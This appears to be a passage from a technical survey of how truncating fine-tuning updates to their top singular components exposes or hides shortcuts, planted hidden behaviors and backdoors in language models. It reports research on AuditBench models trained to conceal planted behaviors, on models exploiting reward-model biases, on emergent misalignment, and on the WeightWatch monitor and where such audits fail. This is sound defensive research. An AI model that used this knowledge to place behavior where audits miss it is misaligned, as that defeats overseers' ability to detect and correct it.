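Sun and Troitskii's fifth dataset most resembles a backdoor. They added a fixed marker to the start of every negative IMDB movie review in the training set, but to none of the positive ones. In the test set, half the reviews of each kind had the marker. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B mostly classified reviews by the marker, so its accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing, and its gap was 83 points. The base model, which had not been trained on the marker, scored 88% with almost no gap.

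They had predicted that truncation would not separate the shortcut from other learning here, because the marker alone predicted every label and the base model could already judge sentiment, leaving little else to learn. As they truncated further, accuracy rose while the gap shrank. With 5% of the components left, the model scored 87% with a gap of about four points. They take these changes together as confirmation that the whole update encoded the shortcut.

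The fact that accuracy rises as the gap narrows is weaker evidence than they suggest. On this test set, the model is wrong because it follows the marker, so anything that weakens its response to the marker must both raise accuracy and narrow the gap, whether that response sits in the high-energy components or the low-energy tail.

How quickly the gap shrinks is more informative. With 20% of the components, the marker model still had about 76% of its gap, whereas the CivilComments version of the same model had 32%. The marker response therefore seems to sit higher in the ranking than the natural shortcut, but not at the very top, since almost all of it disappeared between 20% and 5%. This model's width is 896, and in a matrix with that many components, 5% is about 45. That is more than twice as many as the audit that keeps 20, and about 11 times as many as the one that keeps four.

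An auditor who ran this model with only its top 45 components per matrix would have seen an ordinary sentiment classifier. They might still have found the marker by reading those components, because a direction can be recognizable even when it is too weak to change the model's answer. Researchers have also truncated models with planted behaviors, including AuditBench models cut to a single component.

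The marker appeared in half of the training examples, whereas an attacker usually adds a backdoor trigger to only a small fraction of them. Unlike in the marker experiment, an attacker also usually teaches the model an ordinary task at the same time, so there would be a second behavior to separate from the backdoor. Sun and Troitskii tentatively suggest that broadly useful patterns go to the top, while weaker, less consistent ones go to the tail. This doesn't establish where a backdoor would go, because a trigger is rare in the data but perfectly consistent whenever it appears.

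### What compression loses

Companies that serve many fine-tuned versions of one model can save memory by storing the base model once and a compressed update for each version. Truncation is an obvious way to compress the updates, but it has often worked poorly on those from full fine-tuning.

An early study, *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), compared truncation with a method that stores only the sign of each entry in the update and one scale per matrix. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the signs take up exactly as much space as 128 components stored at the usual 16 bits per number. The table shows the scores before any further calibration. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and MT-Bench rates conversation out of 10.

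| Version of Llama 2-7B | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 13.6 | – |
| Base + top 16 components | 42.6 | 7.1 | 4.73 |
| Base + top 128 components | 43.9 | 17.8 | 5.68 |
| Base + signs only | 41.1 | 18.3 | 6.31 |
| Chat model (full update) | 45.3 | 22.7 | 6.56 |

The top 16 components produced more than half of the improvement on TruthfulQA but made the model worse at math than the base. Evidently, different effects of the same training depend on components at different ranks. The sign version, which preserves something of every direction, came much closer to the chat model in conversation than the top 16 components did. After a short calibration of the scales, it scored 45.0, 20.2 and 6.47 on the three tests, close to the full update on each.

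The losses are also large in heavily trained models. In *D-QRELO*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) truncated the update of a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on a large set of math problems. They reduced the update to one-eighth of its original size, which keeps about 256 of the 4,096 components in a square matrix. They also trained a LoRA adapter of similar size on the same data.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | MATH |
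|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Truncated update | 69.8 | 33.8 |
| LoRA adapter | 74.4 | 49.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 88.9 | 61.2 |

Truncation kept 77% of the gain on GSM8K but only 53% on MATH, which has harder problems. The adapter kept about 80% of the gain on both. So training restricted to a small number of components can produce most of this skill, but full fine-tuning, which has no such limit, put much of it in components that truncation discards.

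Li and colleagues' most direct evidence about the tail comes from comparing two ways to use the same amount of extra storage. Across five models, truncation to one-sixteenth of the original size lost 58.7% of the gain from fine-tuning. When they doubled the storage and used it for more components, the loss fell to 35.6%. When they instead used the extra storage for the signs of everything truncation had left out, the loss fell to 9.0%. The discarded part therefore held most of the missing behavior, in a form that survives very crude rounding.

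A truncated model can also perform worse than both the fine-tuned model and its base. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.3 on MATH, and its base scored 64.2. With a truncated update, it scored 53.9. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same truncated model scored 44.3, between the base's 32.3 and the fine-tuned model's 56.9. An auditor who sees odd behavior in a truncated model therefore can't assume that the fine-tuned model has it too.

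These losses look much worse than the two points of accuracy that Sun and Troitskii lost. The tasks probably explain part of the difference, because Sun and Troitskii's models chose between a few labels, while Li and colleagues' models had to write long solutions. The amount of training also matters. With the same base model, going from 100,000 to 14 million training examples raised the average singular value sevenfold, and truncation became less accurate. Li and colleagues note that simple truncation may work well when the dataset is small. By the tail bound, larger singular values in the tail also raise the maximum effect the tail can have.

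### Reinforcement learning puts its main gain on top

Updates from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, behave quite differently. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) took models trained this way, mostly on math, and kept only the largest component of each matrix's update. The resulting models averaged 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy.

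Their abstract describes this as over 99% of the gains, but the figure is a ratio of accuracies, which is easier to achieve. If training raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, a model that has gained nothing scores 75% on that ratio. Another of their experiments avoids this problem because the model's win rate started near zero. They trained Qwen3-4B to play a simplified form of poker against itself, and its win rate against a Gemini model rose from 3% early in training to 65%. The version with one component per matrix won 62% of its games, which is a strong result even when measured by the gain.

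However, they scaled the component up until the truncated update was as large as the full one. For DAPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, the first component averaged 19.3% of the update's size, or about 4% of its energy, so the scaling multiplied it by roughly five. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) use the same procedure in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* and state that without the scaling, the component would be too small to have its effect.

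The experiment shows that the top direction is sufficient when amplified. In the trained model, where nothing amplifies it, other components must supply part of the effect. Cai and colleagues found that several of the next-strongest components also improved reasoning when tested alone. An auditor who reads the directions can find the main one at the top of the list, but an auditor who runs the truncated model without rescaling it could see much less change than the training made.

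Cai and colleagues also compared training methods. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, as a percentage of the fully trained model's accuracy. In distillation, a model learns from another model's outputs. In on-policy distillation, it learns from corrections to answers it wrote itself. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

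| Training method | First component | Top 10% | Top 50% | Top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Direct preference optimization | 62% | 75% | 88% | 93% |
| On-policy distillation | 56% | 72% | 80% | 89% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.5% | 4% | 12% | 47% |
| Ordinary distillation | 1.5% | 3% | 3.5% | 23% |

The order of the rows is plausible, but the last two are hard to take at face value. A model with 2.5% of the trained accuracy is broken, not just unimproved, since the same base model scored about 62% after a twentieth of its reinforcement learning. In the supervised update, the first component made up 7.7% of the size, so rescaling it would have multiplied it by 13, which might be enough to break a model. Rescaling can't explain the 47% with nine-tenths of the components kept. Li and colleagues' math model kept 55% of its accuracy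 on MATH with about a sixteenth of its components. Cai and colleagues point to large shifts in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent vocabulary items. Reinforcement learning hardly changed these embeddings.

Ye and colleagues found that most of the energy in a reinforcement-learning update lies outside its first component, in a long and regular tail. In one experiment they interrupted training every ten steps and replaced the accumulated update with its first component. The model then earned clearly lower rewards on the training problems but did almost as well on new ones. Some of what normally goes into the tail may therefore help only with the training data, which would make it similar to the shortcuts. However, the interruptions themselves may also have slowed learning.

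Ye and colleagues also tested the models on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions. Keeping only the rescaled first component lowered the score by about four points in four of five models, but raised it from 45.2 to 66.1 in the fifth, whose training had included supervised stages. They conclude that the discarded components maintain safety and general knowledge.

Another possible reading is that the first component itself lowers the safety score. Qwen2.5-7B-R1 scored 77.4 on SafetyBench, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which appears to be the model it started from, scored 78.3. If the tail had simply contained some safety training, removing it should have returned the score to about 78, but the one-component version scored 73.2. The scaling could have caused this drop, or the tail could have been compensating for damage done by the first component. A run with the component at its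 original strength would help to decide between these explanations.

### LoRA has less room for a tail

LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach the same accuracy with very different changes to the weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, decomposed the weight matrices before and after training and compared their singular directions. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to existing directions, while LoRA added what they call intruder dimensions, strong new directions unlike any in the base model. In LLaMA2-7B these appeared in adapters with ranks as high as 256, but an adapter of rank 2,048 trained on math had none and looked much like full fine-tuning.

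The new directions also caused side effects. When Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled them down, the models recovered much of their ability to predict ordinary text, with little loss on the task they had learned. Unintended damage in the LoRA models therefore came from some of the most prominent directions, while much of the damage in the fully fine-tuned models that Abro and Tahir repaired came from the tail. The two rankings are not directly comparable, because Shuttleworth and colleagues ranked the directions of the finished weights and Abro and Tahir ranked those of the update. But both results fit with Sun and Troitskii's failure to find an adapter that matched their truncated updates. In an adapter with few components, the task and its side effects have to fit into the same small space. The tail is therefore mainly a concern for full fine-tuning and for adapters of very high rank.

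### From accidental to deliberate behavior

These experiments show that a tail can contain more than leftover noise. Reliance on shortcuts, damage to unrelated skills and a good part of the skill that the trainer wanted can all depend on components that a truncating audit discards, even when the trainer did not arrange this.

The implications for intentional harm are less clear. If a trainer fine-tunes a model only to comply with harmful requests, harm is the main task, which tends to survive truncation in Sun and Troitskii's experiments. Slipping a few harmful examples into a large, useful dataset creates something closer to a shortcut. The same kind of harm could therefore rank high in one model and low in another, depending on what else the model learned.

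Averages can also mislead here. A shortcut changes accuracy over thousands of examples, so reducing its effect by 68% is a large improvement, but a backdoor only needs to work on one trigger. If truncation cut the backdoor's success rate by 68%, an auditor who knew the trigger would still catch it easily, and an auditor who didn't would be no worse off than before.

The design also shows only that a behavior depends on the tail, not that the behavior is located there. Suppose a model stops refusing a request when the total push against refusal reaches 10, and the top components contribute 8 and the tail 3. Removing the tail restores the refusal, even though most of the push came from the top components, where an auditor might well notice it. To establish that a behavior is hidden in the tail, researchers would also have to test the tail on its own and check that the top components appear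 harmless. They would need to know beforehand what behavior to look for. For shortcuts, this requires labeled groups, and for deliberate harm, researchers would have to plant the behavior themselves.

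## Truncation experiments on models with planted hidden behavior

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and released them so that others could compare auditing methods on models whose hidden behavior is known. Researchers call models with planted behaviors "model organisms." The behaviors include constant flattery and a slant toward Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some appear in ordinary conversation, but others appear only in a particular setting. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

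Sheshadri and colleagues installed each behavior in two ways. In the transcript version, the model learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the document version, it learned from 40,000 invented reports about tests in which a model named PRISM-4 had shown the behavior. During audits, a system prompt told the model that it was PRISM-4.

After this first stage, many of the models admitted the behavior when asked, so a second stage trained them not to. Half of the models learned only from answers with the confession edited out, while the other half were also penalized for the original confessions. After the second stage, all 56 models still show the behavior more strongly than an untrained model does.

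The first stage produces a LoRA adapter of rank 64. The second stage freezes that adapter and trains a new one, and the finished model contains the sum of the two. The behavior and its concealment therefore begin as largely separate matrices, but an auditor who subtracts the base model's weights sees only their sum.

### Keeping one component per matrix

Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, tried to use truncation to separate a planted behavior from its concealment. In one AuditBench adapter, most of the matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so a single component dominated. They guessed that this component held the behavior and that the weaker ones held the concealment. If so, an auditor who kept only the top component would get a model that had the behavior but lacked the training to hide it.

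For each of the 56 models, Naphade and colleagues cut every matrix's update to its largest component, added the result to the base model and asked the truncated model 15 questions. The questions were the same for every model and invited it to confess to unusual habits in general. GPT-5 then read the answers and proposed ten behaviors that the model might have. The audit succeeded if another language model judged that one of the ten was correct. The researchers repeated the whole experiment nine times.

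The model that favors Anthropic researchers shows how the method can work. With its full adapter, it answered one of the questions by saying blandly that it hedged too much on controversial topics. With the adapter truncated to one component per matrix, it said that it might be too agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this by posing as an AI researcher.

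The audit succeeded in 85–98% of attempts on document-trained models but in only 18–38% on transcript-trained ones. It did well on behaviors that show up everywhere, such as deferring to users who are wrong, but badly on those that depend on context, such as hiding messages in text only when there are signs that the model is generating training data.

The investigator agent that Sheshadri and colleagues built succeeded in 35.5% of its runs when it could only chat with the models. With its best tool, it succeeded in 58.0% of runs overall and 83–87% on document-trained models. In that tool, a second model writes many plain-text openings, and the audited model continues them outside the usual chat format. The tool doesn't use the weights. Truncation did somewhat better on document-trained models, but the results aren't directly comparable, because the investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5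 and questioned the models over many turns, whereas GPT-5 only read a fixed set of answers in the truncation experiments.

Naphade and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't decompose the weights. It exaggerates the difference between the fine-tuned model's next-token scores and those of a reference model, and its results matched those of truncation. So the high success rate on document-trained models is only weak evidence about where their behavior sits in the ranking, because a method that doesn't use the ranking uncovers it too.

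### Why truncation worked on only one kind of model

Naphade and colleagues suggest that the first component carries the behavior and the weaker ones carry its concealment, but they call this explanation speculative and unverified. They see no strong theoretical reason why training should sort two behaviors into separate components. The stable ranks of the transcript-trained adapters do fit their explanation. They were less tightly bunched at the low end, so the top component was less dominant in the models where truncation failed.

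They also offer a rival explanation. At best, truncation restores the model as it was before concealment training, and at that point the transcript-trained models confessed only 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the document-trained models. The documents describe the behavior, while the transcripts only demonstrate it, so a transcript-trained model may behave a certain way without being able to describe it.

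A low average confession rate doesn't fully explain the failures. If every transcript-trained model confessed in 10.5% of its answers, independently, 81% of them would confess at least once in 15 answers, and one clear confession should be enough for the investigator. The rival explanation therefore works only if the confessions come from a minority of the models. This seems to be true, since Sheshadri and colleagues report that most transcript-trained models didn't confess reliably before concealment training. Some did so only when the auditor wrote the opening words of the answer.

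The amount of training may also have contributed. Both versions trained on their data once, eight examples at a time, at the same learning rate. The documents took 5,000 steps and the transcripts 750, so the document-trained behavior adapters are probably stronger. Adding a concealment adapter can change each singular value of the behavior adapter by at most the concealment adapter's largest singular value. If the behavior adapter's first component is much stronger than everything else in either adapter, it remains the top component of the sum, almost unchanged. If the two adapters are about equally strong, the top component of the sum can mix both, in which case truncation keeps some of the concealment.

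Anyone with both adapters could check this by comparing the top component of their sum with each adapter. The concealment data also included 1,000 conversations that show the behavior, so even the second adapter wasn't trained only to hide it.

### A model with 52 planted biases

Each AuditBench model has a single planted behavior, which favors an audit that keeps a single component. Naphade and colleagues therefore tried a harder case, a model from a 2025 auditing exercise that had learned to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models (the models that score answers during reinforcement learning). These included preferences for Python variables in camelCase and for numbers with a decimal place, as in "Do 15.0 push-ups". *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that some of the human teams that audited the same model failed, even after tens of researcher-hours.

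The investigator again had ten guesses, so it could identify at most ten of the biases.

| Components kept per matrix | Biases identified | Investigator suspected reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 3 | Yes |

The matrices in this adapter had much higher stable ranks than those in AuditBench, as one would expect if one update encodes 52 habits. Naphade and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and three biases out of a possible ten is a modest score. Without a score for the untruncated adapter, it is also hard to say how much truncation helped. But an auditor who stopped at one component would have found nothing, and the third component was the first to point to the common cause behind the biases.

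### What truncation can expose and what it can remove

Truncation can help or hinder an audit, depending on what it removes. The table shows what an auditor would see in the truncated model in the simplest case, where the behavior and its concealment are each contained entirely in one part of the update.

| | Concealment in the top | Concealment in the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior in the top | Little changes | The behavior comes into the open |
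| Behavior in the tail | The behavior disappears | Both disappear |

If Naphade and colleagues are right, the document-trained models belong in the upper right. In the lower row, the truncated model looks harmless because truncation removed the behavior the auditor was looking for. Sun and Troitskii wanted this effect when they discarded the tail to remove shortcuts from classifiers, but in an audit it gives false reassurance.

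An auditor can't tell from a clean result which row applies. As a precaution, the auditor can also add everything except the top components of the update to the base model and test the result, which takes little compute. If the behavior is in the tail and the concealment is in the top, this version should show the behavior. Monitoring the top directions in the full model, as Zhong and Raghunathan do, avoids deleting anything but leaves the tail unexamined.

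### Removing and restoring a backdoor

*ProjLens* (2026) reports experiments in both directions, on backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that accepts images as well as text. A small network, the projector, converts image features into a form that the language model can read. The researchers trained only the projector, with one poisoned example for every ten clean ones and no limit on the number of components. They built four backdoors, each with a visual trigger:

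- Noise over the whole image makes the model refuse to answer.
- An oil-painting style makes it comply with harmful requests.
- A small icon makes it describe a pink elephant instead of the actual picture.
- A green patch makes it add a fixed phrase to an otherwise normal caption.

The backdoors worked on 82–98% of triggered images. The largest component held about 20% of the energy in most of the updates, and less than half in the update for the harmful-compliance backdoor.

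The researchers then removed the top components from one of the projector's two matrices at a time. Each pair in the table gives the result for the first matrix, then the second. The scores measure correct answers for the refusal backdoor, harmless answers for harmful compliance, and similarity to human captions for the other two, so higher is better. The scores after removal appear to come from triggered images, because the same backdoored model scored much higher on clean ones.

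| Backdoor | Nothing removed | Top component removed | Top two removed | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 6% | 21% / 66% | 70% / 70% | 67% |
| Harmful compliance | 29% | 87% / 38% | 81% / 52% | 99% |
| False caption | 0.18 | 0.24 / 0.39 | 0.25 / 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Added phrase | 0.37 | 0.37 / 0.33 | 0.41 / 0.32 | 0.92 |

*ProjLens* concludes that the backdoors depend on a small number of top components. The first two rows support this well. But even when the researchers removed five components, only about a third of the lost quality was recovered for the false caption, and hardly any for the added phrase. Caption similarity only indirectly measures whether the phrase is still there, but the general conclusion is too strong for these results. The planted behavior may depend on lower-ranked components, or on both matrices at once.

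Before fine-tuning planted the harmful-compliance backdoor, the model gave harmless answers to only 25% of these requests. It learned to be more careful from the clean part of the training data. With one component removed from the first matrix, the fine-tuned model gave harmless answers to 87% of the requests. If this had simply restored the original model's behavior, the score would have been near 25%. Removing the component therefore eliminated most of the backdoor but left much of the newly learned caution, which must depend on other components. Removing five components lowered the score to 76%.

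*ProjLens* also tested adding components of the update back to the clean projector. Removing one component could disable the refusal backdoor, but restoring the backdoor took more than one component per matrix. Adding back the top component of each matrix produced no triggered refusals, while adding back the top three produced refusals on 75.4% of triggered images. The highest rate the paper gives for this test is 89.1%, close to the full update's 91.8%. These results would be expected if several components push toward refusal and the model refuses only when their combined effect is large enough.

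An auditor who ran this model with one component per matrix would therefore have missed the backdoor, even if they knew the trigger. With three components, out of at least a thousand in a projector matrix, they would have seen it most of the time. In this model, the choice between keeping one component and keeping three mattered much more than anything after the third.

### An early result from compressed updates

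Before AuditBench, researchers had noticed that simplifying an update can remove planted harmful behavior. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, applied BitDelta's sign-only compression to the updates of chat models with planted backdoors. They fully fine-tuned each model on 100 triggered examples and 100 normal ones. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the other made it begin its answers with a fixed sentence. The table gives the success rates on triggered prompts after the longest training runs.

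| Model | Harmful compliance: full update | Signs only | Fixed sentence: full update | Signs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47% | 0% | 95% | 9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 65% | 1% | 62% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 66% | 64% | 83% | 34% |
| Qwen2-7B | 76% | 16% | 32% | 0% |

The effect was close to complete in the Llama models and almost absent for harmful compliance in Mistral. Liu and colleagues attribute the exception to the original Mistral model, which relies on a system prompt for safety and complied with 37% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. Compressing the update can move a model back toward its base, but that doesn't help much if the base is unsafe. Ordinary compression of the whole model, rather than the update, left the backdoors intact.

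Liu and colleagues also tested models that they had trained on harmful examples without a trigger, but those results are hard to use because the figures for Llama-2-13B are inconsistent. They report an average harmfulness score of 3.69 on a scale from 1 to 5, with only 26% of answers scoring above 3. Even if those answers all scored 5 and the rest scored 3, the average would be only 3.52.

The compressed models lost their harmful compliance but kept part of what they had otherwise learned. Fine-tuning on the backdoor data raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on trivia questions from 48.2% to 64.3%, and the sign-only version scored 59.2%, keeping about two-thirds of the gain. This difference doesn't show that harmful behavior is especially fragile, because compliance may appear only when the update is strong enough. A moderately weakened update could then lose all of its visible harm but only part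 of its other effects.

Sign compression keeps part of every direction, so its success can't show whether the backdoors were in the top directions or the tail. The result is still a warning to auditors that a simplified copy of a model can pass a safety test the real model would fail.

### When one component is enough

Some harmful behavior fits into a single component. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, starts giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues (2025) showed that a LoRA adapter with just one component can cause this. Rao, Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), training a one-component adapter for Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply as soon as training began.

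Turner and colleagues had also reported a warning sign in the weights, a sudden turn in the adapter's direction during training. When Rao and colleagues alternated between harmful and harmless data, they saw the turn in the first phase but not in later ones, so it didn't reliably accompany changes in behavior. An auditor would also need checkpoints from the training run to look for it.

An adapter with one component has no tail, so any audit that keeps only the largest components keeps all of it. But the result only shows that one component can produce the behavior when training is limited to one. Without that limit, training may produce the same behavior in another way.

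A one-component update can reproduce a push toward misaligned answers even when that push is spread across many components of the original update, ΔW. Suppose that p, a direction of length 1 in a matrix's output, pushes the model toward misaligned answers. For an input x, the update adds (pᵀΔW)x along p. This is one weighted sum of the input's coordinates, however many components ΔW has, so the one-component update p(pᵀΔW) would reproduce the push exactly. But the components found by singular value decomposition are not chosen to match p, so the push along p can be the sum of small contributions from many of them. In the two-by-two example with rows (3, 3) and (1, −1), both components contribute along a p midway between the two output coordinates.

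Something similar seems to happen in full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained every weight of Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice. About 22% of its answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned. In one such model, removing a single direction from the activations cut the rate by about half, from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction made no difference.

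The weight update was much less concentrated. As Drake and Eberstadt kept more of its components, misalignment returned gradually and came close to the full rate within 256 per matrix. In a matrix 5,120 wide, like many in this model, that is the top 5%, so the behavior wasn't deep in the tail. But some audits keep only four or twenty components, and an auditor who ran the model with so few would have seen less misalignment than the full update causes. Drake and Eberstadt trained only one model for each of these curves, so the exact shape may vary between runs.

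In the same truncation test on a model trained on insecure code, misalignment rose slightly at some cuts, but it rose just as much in a control model trained on secure code. So truncation itself, not the insecure code, probably caused the increase. An auditor needs to compare the model with a truncated harmless fine-tune before blaming the training data.

Experiments with insecure code also show how much the limit on components can change what a model learns. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same code with adapters of different ranks.

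| Components allowed per matrix | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% |
| 32 | 5.1% |
| 64 | 1.3% |
| No limit (full fine-tuning) | 0.3% |

They suggest that an adapter with very little room can't learn the narrow skill of writing insecure code, so training uses a general misaligned character that the model already represents. With more room, training can build the narrow skill without that character. The size of the update doesn't seem to be the reason, because misalignment stayed at or below about 1% when they penalized large changes during full fine-tuning. But the pattern may be specific to large models, since the 7B and 14B versions showed little misalignment from insecure code at any rank.

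A higher adapter rank can make a backdoor easier to learn. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), 25 poisoned examples produced a backdoor that worked 52.8% of the time in adapters of rank 8 and 100% of the time at ranks 16 and 32. The rank-8 adapters learned their ordinary task without difficulty, so the lower rank limited only the backdoor. More poisoned examples might have made the backdoor reliable at rank 8 too. The backdoor also didn't necessarily use all 16 components of the rank-16 adapters, because extra rank can make a solution easier to find during training even if most of the behavior ends up in a few components.

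## Experiments that read backdoors from the top directions

Truncating the update changes the model the auditor wants to test. The auditor can instead keep the fine-tuned model intact and look for a backdoor in the update's top components, either by monitoring how the model's activations align with them or by translating them into words.

### Watching activations along the top directions

WeightWatch, the method of Zhong and Raghunathan, has two stages. The first uses only the weights. In each layer, the auditor decomposes the updates to the two matrices that write to the running total: the attention output matrix and the MLP down-projection matrix. The auditor then keeps the output directions of each update's 20 largest components.

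In the second stage, the auditor monitors the model in use. After each layer, they compute the cosine similarity between the running total at every token and each of that layer's directions, and record the lowest and highest values so far for each direction. If an input produces a value more than 0.01 outside any of these ranges, the auditor flags the input and widens the range to include that value. Zhong and Raghunathan keep separate ranges for the user's text and the model's, and ignore the last three layers because including them makes the values less stable.

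The method relies on a backdoor pushing the running total along a direction where ordinary inputs rarely push it as hard. The auditor doesn't need any examples of the trigger. When Zhong and Raghunathan instead looked for the main directions of variation in the activations themselves, they couldn't separate triggered prompts from real user prompts, even with 100 triggered examples in the data, one for every ten ordinary prompts.

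Singular values only determine which directions the monitor watches, and it treats all of those directions the same. The main obstacle to watching every direction is false alarms. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new low along a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new high. With t ranges to watch, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. Llama 2 7B has 29 monitored layers with 40 directions each and two ranges per direction, which makes 2,320 ranges. With 45,000 calibration prompts, the limit is about 10%. The measured rates were much lower, probably because many directions respond to the same inputs and because of the 0.01 tolerance. But an auditor who watched all 4,096 directions of each matrix would need about nine million calibration prompts to keep the same limit.

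### Results by training method

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The table shows how often the monitor flagged triggered inputs before the model began to answer and by the end of the answer. The false positives come from ordinary chats held out from calibration.

| Training | Trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end | False positives |
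|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 27.27% | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | A statement that the year is 2024 | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | A phrase about discussing OpenAI | 96.97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
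| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93.06% | 93.33% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | A fixed string | 99.74% | 99.81% | 0.70% |

Each full fine-tuning row averages 15 checkpoints from three training runs, and the last row averages five models. The false-positive rate stayed below 1% on the held-out chats for every model, but reached 1.3% on a different set of chats for one of the reinforcement-learning models.

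By the end of the answer, the monitor had flagged between 93% and 100% of completions in eight of the nine rows. The exception is the LoRA model with three alternative triggers, at 66.67%, and common trigger words explain at most part of that shortfall. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute it to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the calibration chats, so the normal ranges may already have covered them. They trained a replacement with three rare words and describe the result as much better. The share flagged before the answer rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only from 67% to 70%. The monitor also caught every completion from the two LoRA models whose triggers were phrases about 2024 and OpenAI.

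The training data may be another cause, because the replacement model was trained on an existing backdoor dataset that left it somewhat incoherent. When Zhong and Raghunathan regenerated that data for their fully fine-tuned models, the share of completions flagged rose from 73% to 93% for alternative triggers and from 56% to 100% for combined ones. Another possible explanation is that the monitor always caught two of the three triggers and always missed the third, which would give exactly two-thirds if the test used them equally often.

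Truncation probably wasn't the cause. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' reproduction, the LoRA recipe for these backdoors uses rank-8 adapters. Their updates have at most 8 components, so keeping the top 20 discards nothing. The LoRA rows are therefore not evidence about the tail, whether the monitor succeeded or failed. The other rows are more informative because the auditor kept only 20 of about 4,096 components.

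The reinforcement-learning models also show why it helps to monitor each direction separately. A simpler monitor measures the distance between the fine-tuned model's activations and those of its base model. On one of the five models, it flagged 11.5% of harmful prompts with the trigger but 71.6% of those without it. Safety training had changed the activations more than the backdoor had. WeightWatch can separate the two changes if they lie along different directions, and it flagged every triggered prompt.

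### The twelfth direction

Zhong and Raghunathan examine one of these reinforcement-learning models in detail and find a direction that cleanly separates prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. The direction, labeled O4_u11, is the twelfth component of the attention-output matrix in layer 4, since the numbering starts at zero. An auditor who kept only the top four or even ten components would have discarded it.

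The twelfth component can hold at most one-twelfth of a matrix's energy, because eleven others are at least as strong. It would hold less in an update as flat as the one Altaf measured in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the largest component averaged 4.2%.

Other examples in the same paper also involve lower-ranked directions. In a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books, a question about the books activated the eleventh direction of one matrix and the first of another. In a model trained to forget hazardous biology, the activated directions were the thirteenth of one matrix and the second and third of another.

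Using fewer directions might still have detected the backdoor, since other directions may respond to the same trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan report results only for 20 directions, so their results don't show whether fewer would have been enough.

The way training changes a matrix gives a reason to expect a trigger near the top. If a matrix repeatedly receives the same input x, each training step changes it by an output direction times xᵀ, so the total change has a single component, whose input direction is x. A hundred changes of size 1 with the same input and output directions add up to one component of strength 100. If their input directions are instead at right angles to one another, and so are their output directions, they give a hundred components of strength 1. Poisoned examples all contain the trigger and often require a similar change in the answer, so their changes should reinforce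 one another. How high the resulting component ranks depends on the number of poisoned examples and on what else the model is learning consistently.

The amount of training data on a topic doesn't by itself reliably predict whether the topic will show up in the top directions. Zhong and Raghunathan passed a million chats through OLMo 7B, whose training data is public, and had GPT-5.1 describe the chats that lined up most strongly with each top direction. Refusals made up about 1% of the supervised training examples and appeared in 16 descriptions, while politics made up 3.7% and appeared in none. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up 0.13% and appeared in three. The descriptions may partly reflect the chats rather than the training, since two other companies' models also had Midjourney directions when given the same chats.

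### Decoding the top directions into words

WeightWatch can catch a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. The method from Petrowitsch and colleagues needs no triggered inputs. It takes output directions from the same two matrices per layer as WeightWatch, but keeps four from each matrix and translates them into vocabulary tokens.

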